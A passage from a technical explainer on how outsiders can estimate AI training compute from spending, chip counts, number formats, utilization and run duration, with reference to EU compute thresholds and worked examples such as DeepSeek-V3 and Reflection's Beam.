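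The published figure does not include the cost of buying the hardware. Erben and colleagues report a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days for the run. If each chip cost as much as an H100 does at Epoch AI's cost per watt, the cluster was worth about $77 million, 14 times the published figure.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the sum also leaves out earlier research and experiments. The calculation has no term for salaries or data either. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. An observer who starts from a model's total development cost must subtract such costs before dividing by a price per chip-hour.

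### How accurate cost estimates are

Cottier and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from chips and chip-hours to dollars, and estimated how far off their results might be. In the table, 1 is their estimate, and the true cost has a 90% chance of being within the range.

| Cost | GPUs | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Lost value plus electricity | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

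They gave each input a plausible range, then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. The ranges are partly judgment. For example, they used a range of 1.3 to 2.1 for the ratio of server cost to chip cost, although the three ratios they could calculate were all between 1.54 and 1.69.

The error in the purchase cost comes mostly from the chip price, which is estimated to be accurate within a factor of 2 for GPUs and 4 for TPUs. The lost value also depends on the price, but for GPUs more of the error comes from the number of chip-hours, which is known only within a factor of 3.

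Starting from dollars is somewhat easier for an outsider, because chip-hours are the result of the calculation rather than an input. If the errors are independent, removing the factor of 3 from the range for GPUs leaves a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 2, or an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4, so money is a less precise starting point than power even when the outsider knows the exact sum and what it paid for.

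The developers of two models disclosed both the cost and the computing used, which makes it possible to check estimates of chip-hours from spending. BLOOM, an open language model from an international research project, took 1.16 million hours on A100s and cost $3 million. Dividing $3 million by the rent that Cottier and colleagues assumed, about $1.71 an hour, gives 1.75 million chip-hours, which is 1.5 times the true number. Much of the excess is because the $3 million also paid for experiments. For Meta's OPT-175B, which cost $1.98 million according to the training logbook, the same method gives about 1.3 times the true number.

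The errors are larger if the observer mistakes these sums for lost value, with results 3.8 times too high for BLOOM and 2.8 times too high for OPT-175B. Cottier and colleagues found that, across all the models they studied, costs based on rent were about twice those based on lost value. For B200s in August 2026, the ratio was closer to three.

### A limit in dollars

A law could also set its threshold in dollars. Erben and colleagues, citing an earlier study, equated the EU's 1e25 FLOP with about $7 million. They found a dollar threshold feasible but saw little advantage in it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether salaries and experiments count as training costs, and keep adjusting the amount because a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. If $7 million bought 1e25 FLOP when the law took effect, it would buy 4.5e25 five years later.

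But rental prices have risen recently. At one-year contract prices, $7 million bought 4.1 million H100-hours in October 2025 and 3.0 million in March 2026. A limit set in dollars would have allowed 28% fewer H100-hours after those five months, even if lawmakers had changed nothing.

$7 million may still be the right price for 1e25 FLOP for some buyers but not others. With the 8-bit format and 30% utilization assumed for the invented site, that much compute takes about 1.9 million chip-hours on B200s or 4.7 million on H100s.

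| Chip and price per hour | Cost of 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| B200, owner's cost in Epoch AI's model, $2.00 | $3.7 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index, $3.68 | $6.8 million |
| B200, Silicon Data, $5.65 | $10 million |
| H100, one-year contract, $2.35 | $11 million |
| B200, Nebius on demand, $8.50 | $16 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand, $4.50 | $21 million |
| B200, Amazon spot, $14 | $26 million |

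The $7 million figure is near the bottom of this range. Every cost would double in a 16-bit format at the same utilization. Under a $7 million limit, a company that owns its B200s could use about 1.9e25 FLOP, while a customer renting the same chips at Nebius' on-demand price could use 4.5e24 FLOP.

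## From a number of chips to peak operations per second

A site's capacity is its number of chips times the peak speed of each. The number of chips can come from power, spending, sales estimates or company statements. Peak speeds are public, but a chip's data sheet lists several, and the ones that matter for AI can differ by a factor of eight.

### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each large manufacturer has sold. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, its comments to investors indicate roughly how that revenue splits between chip generations, and the press and analysts report prices. These figures imply that Nvidia took in about $126 billion from H100s and H200s (an H100 with more memory) up to October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

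Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and the B300. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. Huang's figures are not a fully independent check on the model, because the analysts had raised some of their H100 prices partly in response to them.

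Other manufacturers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and divides them by the estimated production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips rely on one company disclosure, the size of a few known data centers and a few analyst estimates. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the upper end is roughly twice the lower end. Its analysts are most confident in their Nvidia figures and least confident in their Trainium figures.

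An observer of one site needs to know who has the chips, and this is harder. Epoch AI allocates the chips sold to several large owners and puts the rest under "Other", where any company that kept its purchases quiet would also end up. Many owners then rent their chips out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

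| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers. SpaceXAI, by contrast, kept most of its chips at two well-documented sites in Memphis.

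Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute from the 1.9 GW of power the company disclosed having at the end of 2025, which it converts to chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia generations. If the 1.9 GW is IT power, it would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a B200 in a GB200 server. That range is close to the estimate's whole 90% interval, so even with an exact power figure, the compute estimate remains very uncertain when the chip type is a guess.

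When Epoch AI infers a site's chip type, it assumes a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its use, but this delay is also uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. The delay could also be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, well before they reach a data center. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

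These methods work much less well where buyers hide their purchases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI models need, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk still claims only that the figure is right within a factor of ten, because smuggling and foreign rentals leave so few records.

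### What a company means by a chip

A company's own chip count helps only if the observer knows what the company was counting. The double meaning of "GB200" is part of the problem, but counts of B200s come in at least four units:

| What one unit means | B200 chips per unit |
|---|---|
| A piece of silicon, two of which make up a B200 | ½ |
| A B200 | 1 |
| A GB200 module | 2 |
| A GB200 NVL72 server | 72 |

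Huang used the smallest unit. He spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI reads as 3 million chips.

The power a company uses can often show which unit it is counting. If it announces "48,000 GB200s", the hardware would need about 100 MW of IT power if the company means chips, 200 MW if it means modules and 7.2 GW if it means servers. An estimate of IT power accurate to within a factor of 1.4 rules out servers and makes one of the other two readings much more likely. A smaller source of error is that Nvidia rates a B200 in a GB200 server about 10% faster than a B200 sold on its own.

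### Number formats and sparsity

Computers store a decimal number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. More digits make the number more precise, and a longer exponent allows larger and smaller numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits. It can represent numbers from about 1e-38 to 1e38, with 128 steps between 1 and 2. The more precise of the two common FP8 formats uses 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for the digits. Its largest value is 448, according to Nvidia, and it has 8 steps between 1 and 2, compared with 2 steps for FP4.

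Chips process shorter numbers faster. A chip multiplies roughly as people do on paper, combining each digit of one number with each digit of the other, so the circuit for shorter numbers is smaller and uses less energy. Memory and wiring can also deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. Chip designers therefore usually get about twice the peak speed each time they halve the number of bits.

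The table shows peak performance in units of 1e15 FLOP/s. The GB300 server, a newer product than the GB200, uses B300 chips.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | not supported |
| B200 in a GB200 server | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| B300 in a GB300 server | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |

The B300 doesn't follow this pattern. Nvidia increased its 4-bit speed, which is useful mainly for running models, by half and left the other two speeds unchanged.

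All of these figures are "dense", which means that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can also skip half of them if two of every four numbers in a block are zero, a feature called sparsity. Nvidia normally advertises the speed with sparsity, which is twice the dense figure. The H100's data sheet, for example, gives 3.96e15 FLOP/s for FP8. Few models have zeros in the right places, and as far as Epoch AI knows, developers of the largest models don't train with sparsity. The advertised figure therefore has to be halved. (The B300's 4-bit speed is an exception here too, since sparsity adds only a third.)

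### Which formats developers use

Outsiders seldom know which number format a particular training run used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) searched the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released since 2008 and identified the training format of 272. It could not identify the format of many of the best-known recent models because their developers had published so little. Often even the chip is unknown. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, found that few developers disclose their training hardware, even though anyone can download these models.

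BF16 was still the usual format among the models Epoch AI could identify in May 2025. Earlier formats had taken three to four years to spread, which suggested FP8 would become standard by about 2028. But developers with the largest training runs tend to adopt new formats first, so the largest models were probably ahead of that schedule. Epoch AI's data center methodology now assumes that most of the largest models use 8-bit numbers, based on its analysts' understanding of the industry rather than a count.

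Several developers have reported training models in FP8. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in FP8, after tests on two smaller models in which the loss (the model's prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. The translation company DeepL trained its language models in FP8 and now runs them in that format too.

The evidence for FP4 is thinner. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares models with 8 billion parameters, trained on several hundred billion tokens in BF16, two kinds of FP8 and Nvidia's version of FP4. The losses in BF16 and FP8 were nearly the same throughout. The FP4 loss was slightly higher but fell just as steadily, and Nvidia found only minor differences when it tested the finished models. But such a run takes a few times 1e22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, hundreds of times less than the EU's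 threshold of 1e25. Small losses of precision could matter more in a longer run, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in a format that makes its newest chips look fast.

In an "8-bit" run, developers use an 8-bit format (FP8) for most of the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the operations, but keep the steps most sensitive to rounding in 16 or 32 bits. An observer can use the FP8 peak for the whole run, and the slower steps then lower the utilization.

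For the B200, a wrong guess between BF16 and FP8 changes the estimated peak by a factor of two. The error can be larger for older AI models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one Nvidia V100. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix multiplication, and these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

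### H100-equivalents

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI defines it as

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979e15**

where 1.979e15 is the H100's own dense 8-bit peak. A B200 in a GB200 server counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and Google's TPU v7 as about 2.3. The unit is more informative than a bare number of chips, since the mix of chips keeps changing. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but their combined peak performance doubled because the newer ones are faster.

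The definition has changed over time. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) compared chips by their 16-bit speed. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed doesn't matter for the B200, which is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in both formats, but it does matter for chips whose speed doesn't exactly double from 16-bit to 8-bit.

The formula doesn't include memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 GB of memory for the H100, which can read 3.35 TB per second, and 141 GB for the H200, which can read 4.8 TB per second. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent because the two have the same peak FLOP/s. The formula also omits the connections between chips, so 10,000 H100s spread over ten cities count the same as 10,000 in one building.

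For inference, these omissions can matter more than peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve when a model works on long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the results, puts the inference capacity of a B300 in a GB300 server at 8 times that of an H200, though the B300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. The index also has large errors. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half what the index predicted.

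Training depends less on memory than this kind of inference does, and the utilization figure accounts for any slowdown from memory or the network. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating training compute. However, they don't account for the number format used in training, because the formula always uses the 8-bit speed. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that trains in BF16 can perform only half as many operations per second as the 8-bit speed implies.

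### Does an 8-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". Two sites with the same chips can therefore reach the threshold at different times. At the same utilization, a site that trains in FP8 takes half as long as one that trains in 16-bit precision.

Training a given model takes about 6 × N × D operations in any number format, so the threshold isn't unfair to developers who use short formats. A site that trains in FP8 crosses it sooner because, by that date, it has trained a larger model or used more data.

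The alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. American export controls on chips already use such a measure, called total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the bits of the format. The H100 and H200 exceed the limit almost tenfold, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Weighting could also let an outside observer estimate a site's weighted capacity without knowing the format, since an H100 has the same score in BF16 (989e12 × 16) as in FP8 (1,979e12 × 8). This works less well for the B300, which scores 1.5 times as high in FP4 as in BF16 or FP8.

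But weighting operations by precision would make it easy for developers to stay under a limit on training. Suppose the EU kept its threshold at 1e25 for 16-bit operations but counted each FP8 operation as half and each FP4 operation as a quarter. A developer could then use 2e25 FLOP in FP8 or 4e25 in FP4 before any extra duties applied. If an FP8 run produces nearly the same model as a BF16 run of the same size, as the published results suggest, a model could get twice the useful training without triggering those duties. Nvidia's results might justify a small discount for FP4, but nothing near a factor of four.

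Counting operations equally, whatever their number format, is also simpler. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends that laws refer to "operations" of any type, so that a change of format can't take a model outside the law. The 2023 US executive order on AI did this by referring to "integer or floating-point operations". Heim also argues against adjusting the count for better algorithms, because regulators can measure and verify a raw count more easily and developers know it before training starts. The same reasoning applies to formats, since weighting operations by format would require developers to record how many bits each step of a mixed-precision run used, and inspectors to check those records.

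So the better rule depends on what the law limits. Weighting operations by their number of bits suits a limit on chips or sites, because their owners can switch number formats at will. For a limit on training a model, counting all operations equally is closer to what the developer gets out of the run, though an outside observer then also has to guess which format the run used.

### The invented site

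The hypothetical site's FP8 peak of 2.4e20 FLOP/s equals about 121,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares this peak with the site's peak in other formats and with the peak of the 69,000 H100s that could run on the same power. The last column shows how long the site would take to perform 1e25 FLOP in each format, assuming 30% utilization for all of them, although real runs tend to have lower utilization in formats with fewer bits.

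| Chips and format | Peak FLOP/s | Time to 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 B200s, FP4 | 4.8e20 | 19 hours |
| 48,000 B200s, FP8 | 2.4e20 | 39 hours |
| 48,000 B200s, BF16 | 1.2e20 | 77 hours |
| 69,000 H100s, FP8 | 1.4e20 | 68 hours |
| 69,000 H100s, BF16 | 6.8e19 | 136 hours |

Someone who knows the power exactly, but not the chip or the number format, is left with a sevenfold range of estimates. No developer is known to have used FP4 for a run of this size, and ruling it out narrows the range to a factor of 3.5.

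Careless reading can cause a larger error than any of these uncertainties. Someone who mistakes "48,000 GB200s" for a count of modules, and multiplies by the advertised 4-bit speed with sparsity, gets 1.9e21 FLOP/s. If the site trains in BF16, this estimate is 16 times the site's true peak.

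## Utilization: how much of the peak a training run achieves

The invented site's chips could perform 2.4e20 operations per second in FP8 if they never had to wait, but in a real training run they spend most of their time waiting. Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the fraction of the peak that a run turns into useful work:

**utilization = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

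The operations per token are about 6 × N. Many developers add the work of the attention mechanism, as in the formula that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's PaLM model:

**operations per token = 6 × N + 12 × layers × width × tokens of context**

The attention term can be counted in two ways. For a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9e9 operations per token, of which 12.9e9 are attention. A language model relates each token only to the ones before it, so it needs only half of those attention operations. Counting only that half would lower the reported utilization by 11% at the same training speed. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) distinguishes "causal" MFU, which counts the necessary half, from "non-causal" MFU, which counts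 all the attention operations.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse with it

*Hardware FLOP utilization* counts every operation the chips perform, including those that recalculate intermediate results to save memory. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, a run with an MFU of 30% has a hardware FLOP utilization of 40%. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers don't have to count the recalculation, so the hardware formula has to use MFU. A developer who read the total from the chips' counters might get 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, when only 7.5e24 count. Under this rule, two developers who train the same model on the same data also get the same total, even if one is short of memory and recalculates more.

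*GPU utilization*, which monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi display, is the percentage of time in which a chip is running any calculation. A chip that is mostly waiting for its memory can still show close to 100% utilization. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on six kinds of GPU and recorded both MFU and GPU utilization. When a chip processed one text at a time, its MFU was below 1.3%, but GPU utilization was 40–55% for the Nvidia chips and 100% for the AMD chip.

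*Goodput* is the fraction of time in which the cluster is making progress. The AI developer Reflection defines it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) as the time spent on training steps that survive into the final model, divided by the length of the run. Crashes, restarts and repeated steps lower it. Developers usually measure MFU only while the model is training, so an observer who counts every second from the start of a run to its end needs the product:

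**utilization over the whole run = utilization while training × goodput**

### What keeps the chips waiting

An H100 can perform 989e12 operations per second in BF16 but can read only 3.35e12 bytes per second from its memory. To run at its peak rate, it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications achieve this because the chip reads a parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Other steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, involve only a few operations per number, so they fall short of this ratio. Small models also have lower utilization because their matrices are small. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, reports a utilization of about one half for the mid-sized models but only about one eighth for the smallest, which has 160 million parameters.

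Larger models need many chips, which have to exchange results. Chips that process different texts combine their parameter changes after each batch, and chips that share a layer exchange partial results within it. Developers try to run these transfers during the calculations, but both can need the same circuits. At Reflection, the program that rescaled numbers between layers took up so much of each chip that transfers stalled. Replacing it shortened every training step by 10%. A link inside one of Reflection's server racks carries 18 times as much data per chip as a link between racks, so the engineers kept the chips that exchange the most data in the same rack.

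Developers may also split a model by layers, so that one group of chips handles the first layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group runs out of work before the others. With a simple schedule, the idle fraction is

**(stages − 1) ÷ (stages + pieces − 1)**

where the stages are the groups of chips and the pieces are the parts into which the developer divides each batch. With 8 stages and 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time. More pieces reduce the waiting, but each piece then has fewer tokens, which makes the matrix multiplications less efficient.

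Mixture-of-experts models add to all of these problems. In each mixture-of-experts layer, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 subnetworks, called experts. Each expert therefore handles one token in 32 on average, and the chip uses each parameter it reads for fewer tokens. The experts are spread over many chips, so every such layer has to send tokens to other chips and back. If too many tokens are sent to the same expert, the other chips sit idle until that expert's chip finishes.

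### Failures and restarts

Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 B300s for 21.9 days, and the run had to recover from 103 interruptions. It typically took 9.7 minutes to detect the problem, restart and complete the next step. The chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it fully recovered. Goodput was 77%. Of the five days lost, 1.7 went to other uses of the cluster and the rest to restarts and repeated work. The engineers relaunched the run with better fault detection and other fixes, and goodput rose to 92% for the last 3.4 days.

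The slow recovery does not count against goodput, but it lowers the average MFU. Utilization was 21% at full speed and 18% over all the steps. Multiplying 18% by the goodput of 77% gives about 14% for the whole run. The operation count gives nearly the same result:

- 6 × 23.4e9 active parameters × 23.8e12 tokens = 3.3e24 FLOP
- 6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 2.25e15 FLOP/s = 2.6e25 FLOP at the peak
- 3.3e24 ÷ 2.6e25 = 13%

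An observer who applied the 21% to the whole 21.9 days would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 1.6.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Erben and colleagues put the interval between failures at about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. For the invented site's 48,000 chips, that would mean about an hour between failures, or 36 minutes at Beam's rate. A restart took Reflection roughly an hour, including the slow return to full speed, so a site of that size could hardly train at all with the same procedures. Its operator would have to recover much faster or keep the run going without the failed chips. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and kept the others as spares, which did less urgent work in the meantime.

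### Measured values

Analysts who don't know a run's utilization usually assume 30–50%. Epoch AI's older guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, while the European Commission used 50% for Model H. Reported values vary widely. According to the guide, utilization was 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43–52% when trying to maximize it. A later Epoch AI analysis of 22 models found that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 per year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so it may not have grown at all.

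The table lists more recent values. All of them are relative to the chip's BF16 peak. For *Neurograf v1*, this follows from the reported speeds. The GH200 data come from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how to train desired behavior into models from the start. GH200s are Hopper chips, like the H100.

| Model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters | 4 H100s | about 12% |
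| Neurograf, mid-sized | 4 H100s | about 50% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 1.7 billion parameters | 80 GH200s | about 39% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3 billion parameters | 160 GH200s | about 42% |
| Beam, main training | 6,144 B300s | 21% at full speed, 18% on average |
| Beam, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | B300s | 13.7% |
| Beam, texts of up to 512,000 tokens | B300s | 7.7% |

Beam's low utilization has several possible causes. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters and uses less than 5% of them for each token, while the models on GH200s are small enough to avoid many of the delays. The B300 is also harder to keep busy. Reflection's links between racks carry 400 gigabits per second for each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same speed for the links between DeepSeek's H800 servers, but a B300 calculates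 more than twice as fast as an H800.

Part of the decline with longer texts comes from the counting method, because Reflection leaves attention out of its operation count. Attention is only about 2% of the work in the main training, but it takes up more of the chips' time as texts get longer.

Utilization also depends on which peak is used. Reflection's 21% is based on a peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s, the rating of a lower-power version of the B300. With the 2.5e15 FLOP/s that Nvidia gives for a B300 in a GB300 server, it would be 19%.

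Beam is Reflection's first openly released model, so its utilization may be low for a Blackwell chip, and one run can't establish a typical value. But it shows the risk of applying the usual assumption to new hardware. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which estimates the computing needed to train robots, assumes 40% of the same 2.25e15 FLOP/s. If utilization were as low as Beam's, the assumed speed would be nearly twice the true speed, even before accounting for any restarts.

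### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of format

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate the utilization of a large run in FP8. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, not counting the later stages of training:

- 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP
- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.6e9 chip-seconds
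- 9.6e9 × 1.979e15 FLOP/s = 1.9e25 FLOP at the FP8 peak, so utilization was 17%
- 9.6e9 × 989e12 FLOP/s = 9.5e24 FLOP at the BF16 peak, so utilization was 35%

Both percentages describe the same run, and each gives the right answer with its own peak. An observer who mixes them up is wrong by a factor of two:

| Peak | Utilization | Estimate | Compared with 3.3e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 17.3% | 3.3e24 | correct |
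| BF16 | 34.6% | 3.3e24 | correct |
| FP8 | 34.6% | 6.6e24 | 2 times too high |
| BF16 | 17.3% | 1.6e24 | half |
| FP8 | 40% (a typical assumption) | 7.6e24 | 2.3 times too high |
| BF16 | 40% | 3.8e24 | 1.2 times too high |

The more likely mistake is pairing the FP8 peak with a BF16 utilization, because most published utilization values come from BF16 runs. When a run mixes formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the lowest-precision one, and accept that this may overestimate the compute. Combining the FP8 peak with a typical BF16 utilization would overestimate DeepSeek-V3's compute by more than a factor of two.

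Training in FP8 doubles the peak but speeds up the run by less than that, because only the matrix multiplications go twice as fast. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds in BF16, of which the multiplications would take 40 at peak speed. Utilization is then 40%. In FP8 the multiplications take 20 milliseconds, and if the other 60 stay the same, the step takes 80. The run is 1.25 times as fast, and utilization is 25% of the FP8 peak or 50% of the BF16 peak. Real runs should gain somewhat more, since 8-bit numbers also take less time to move.

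An observer therefore has to choose the format and utilization together. The simplest way is to use the BF16 peak throughout and assume a somewhat higher utilization if the run may be in FP8. Not knowing the format then adds less uncertainty than the twofold difference in peak speed suggests. Many researchers already report utilization this way. DeepSeek's own follow-up uses the BF16 peak for its FP8 model, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses it for every run. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses it even for FP4, where the chip's peak is four times its BF16 peak, and calls the result "BF16 MFU". A BF16 MFU of 60% would be 15% of the FP4 peak.

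### Reinforcement learning

After the main training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, and this step uses chips very differently from the rest of training.

A model writes one token at a time, and the chips read the active parameters from memory again for each new token. One read can serve several answers at once, but the chips still perform few operations per byte. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates about 11 operations per byte for a model like DeepSeek-V3 writing 64 answers at once. At that ratio, an H100's memory bandwidth limits it to 3.7e13 FLOP/s, less than 2% of its FP8 peak. Reading a prompt is much more efficient, at around 1,000 operations per byte,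 because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together.

Reflection used about 10,500 B300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. About 80–84% of the chips generated answers (3.9 to 5.4 for each chip that updated parameters). If the chips generating answers achieved 2% of their peak and the rest achieved 14%, roughly the utilization in Beam's training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the average would be between 4% and 5%. Reinforcement learning would then have performed fewer operations than the main training, despite using more than twice as many chip-hours.

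The 2% is a calculation for one setup, and developers can raise it by having the model generate more answers at once. Utilization measurements for the whole process seem to be missing, and reported figures can mislead. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the reinforcement learning software VERL reports MFU only for the parameter updates, not for generating answers. In the example with 2% and 14%, applying 14% to every chip would overestimate compute by a factor of about three.

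### Why power draw is a poor guide

Utilization is hard to infer from power draw, because a chip uses a lot of power even when it does little useful work. In Enskat and Wiesner's experiments, processing 128 texts at a time instead of one raised utilization by a factor of 36 to 72, but power by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. On the A100, utilization rose from 0.4% to 28%, and power from 189 to 307 W. In measurements that Newkirk and colleagues analyzed, an H100 server drew 59% as much power when training an image classifier as when training a language model, although its GPUs were active only 36% of the time during the classifier training.

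Power is a better guide to utilization when calculation speed limits the chips, as in most large training runs. For a known GPU, number format and batch size, Enskat and Wiesner could predict power from utilization with an average error of about 1%. Estimating utilization from power is harder, because each percentage point of utilization adds only about 4.5 W on the A100. An error of 10% in a reading of 300 W therefore changes the estimate by about seven points. An outsider is also unlikely to know the batch size or to have calibrated the same type of chip. The experiments used single chips, so they don't cover the power that chips use while waiting for each other, or while running the meaningless calculations that Meta uses to fill those pauses.

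### The invented site

The estimate of 5.6e26 FLOP assumes 30% of the FP8 peak for all 90 days. The table replaces this with values from actual runs.

| Basis | Peak | Utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | FP8 | 30% | 5.6e26 FLOP |
| Small models on GH200s | BF16 | 40% | 3.7e26 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 17% | 3.2e26 FLOP |
| Beam, including restarts | BF16 | 11.5% | 1.1e26 FLOP |

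The original assumption is optimistic, because 30% of the B200's FP8 peak equals 60% of its BF16 peak, which is higher than any of the recent measurements above. Companies with the largest training runs may have more efficient software than Reflection or DeepSeek, but they rarely publish their utilization, so an outsider can't rule out a value well below 30%.

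## How long a run lasts and how many chips it uses

At 30% utilization, the invented site performs about 6.2e24 useful operations a day, and its training compute is that figure multiplied by the number of days the run lasts. An estimate that assumes 90 days would be double the true value if the run took 45.

Run duration is the time from the first training step of the final training run to the last. An observer who knows the chip-hours doesn't need the duration to estimate training compute. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta reported 5.0 million H100-hours for Llama 4 Scout's pre-training, the main training on general data. That could mean 2,000 chips for 104 days or 20,000 chips for about 10 days, and the training compute would be the same at equal utilization.

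A published duration can also include the evaluation and safety testing after training. The disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, allow for such durations.

### Why outsiders rarely know the duration

Outsiders can't see when a run starts, because the same chips may have been running experiments or serving customers the day before. The end is just as hard to see, because developers usually keep working on a model for weeks or months after the run before they release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told employees that pre-training of a model code-named Spud was finished and that he expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". Outsiders learned this only because the memo leaked.

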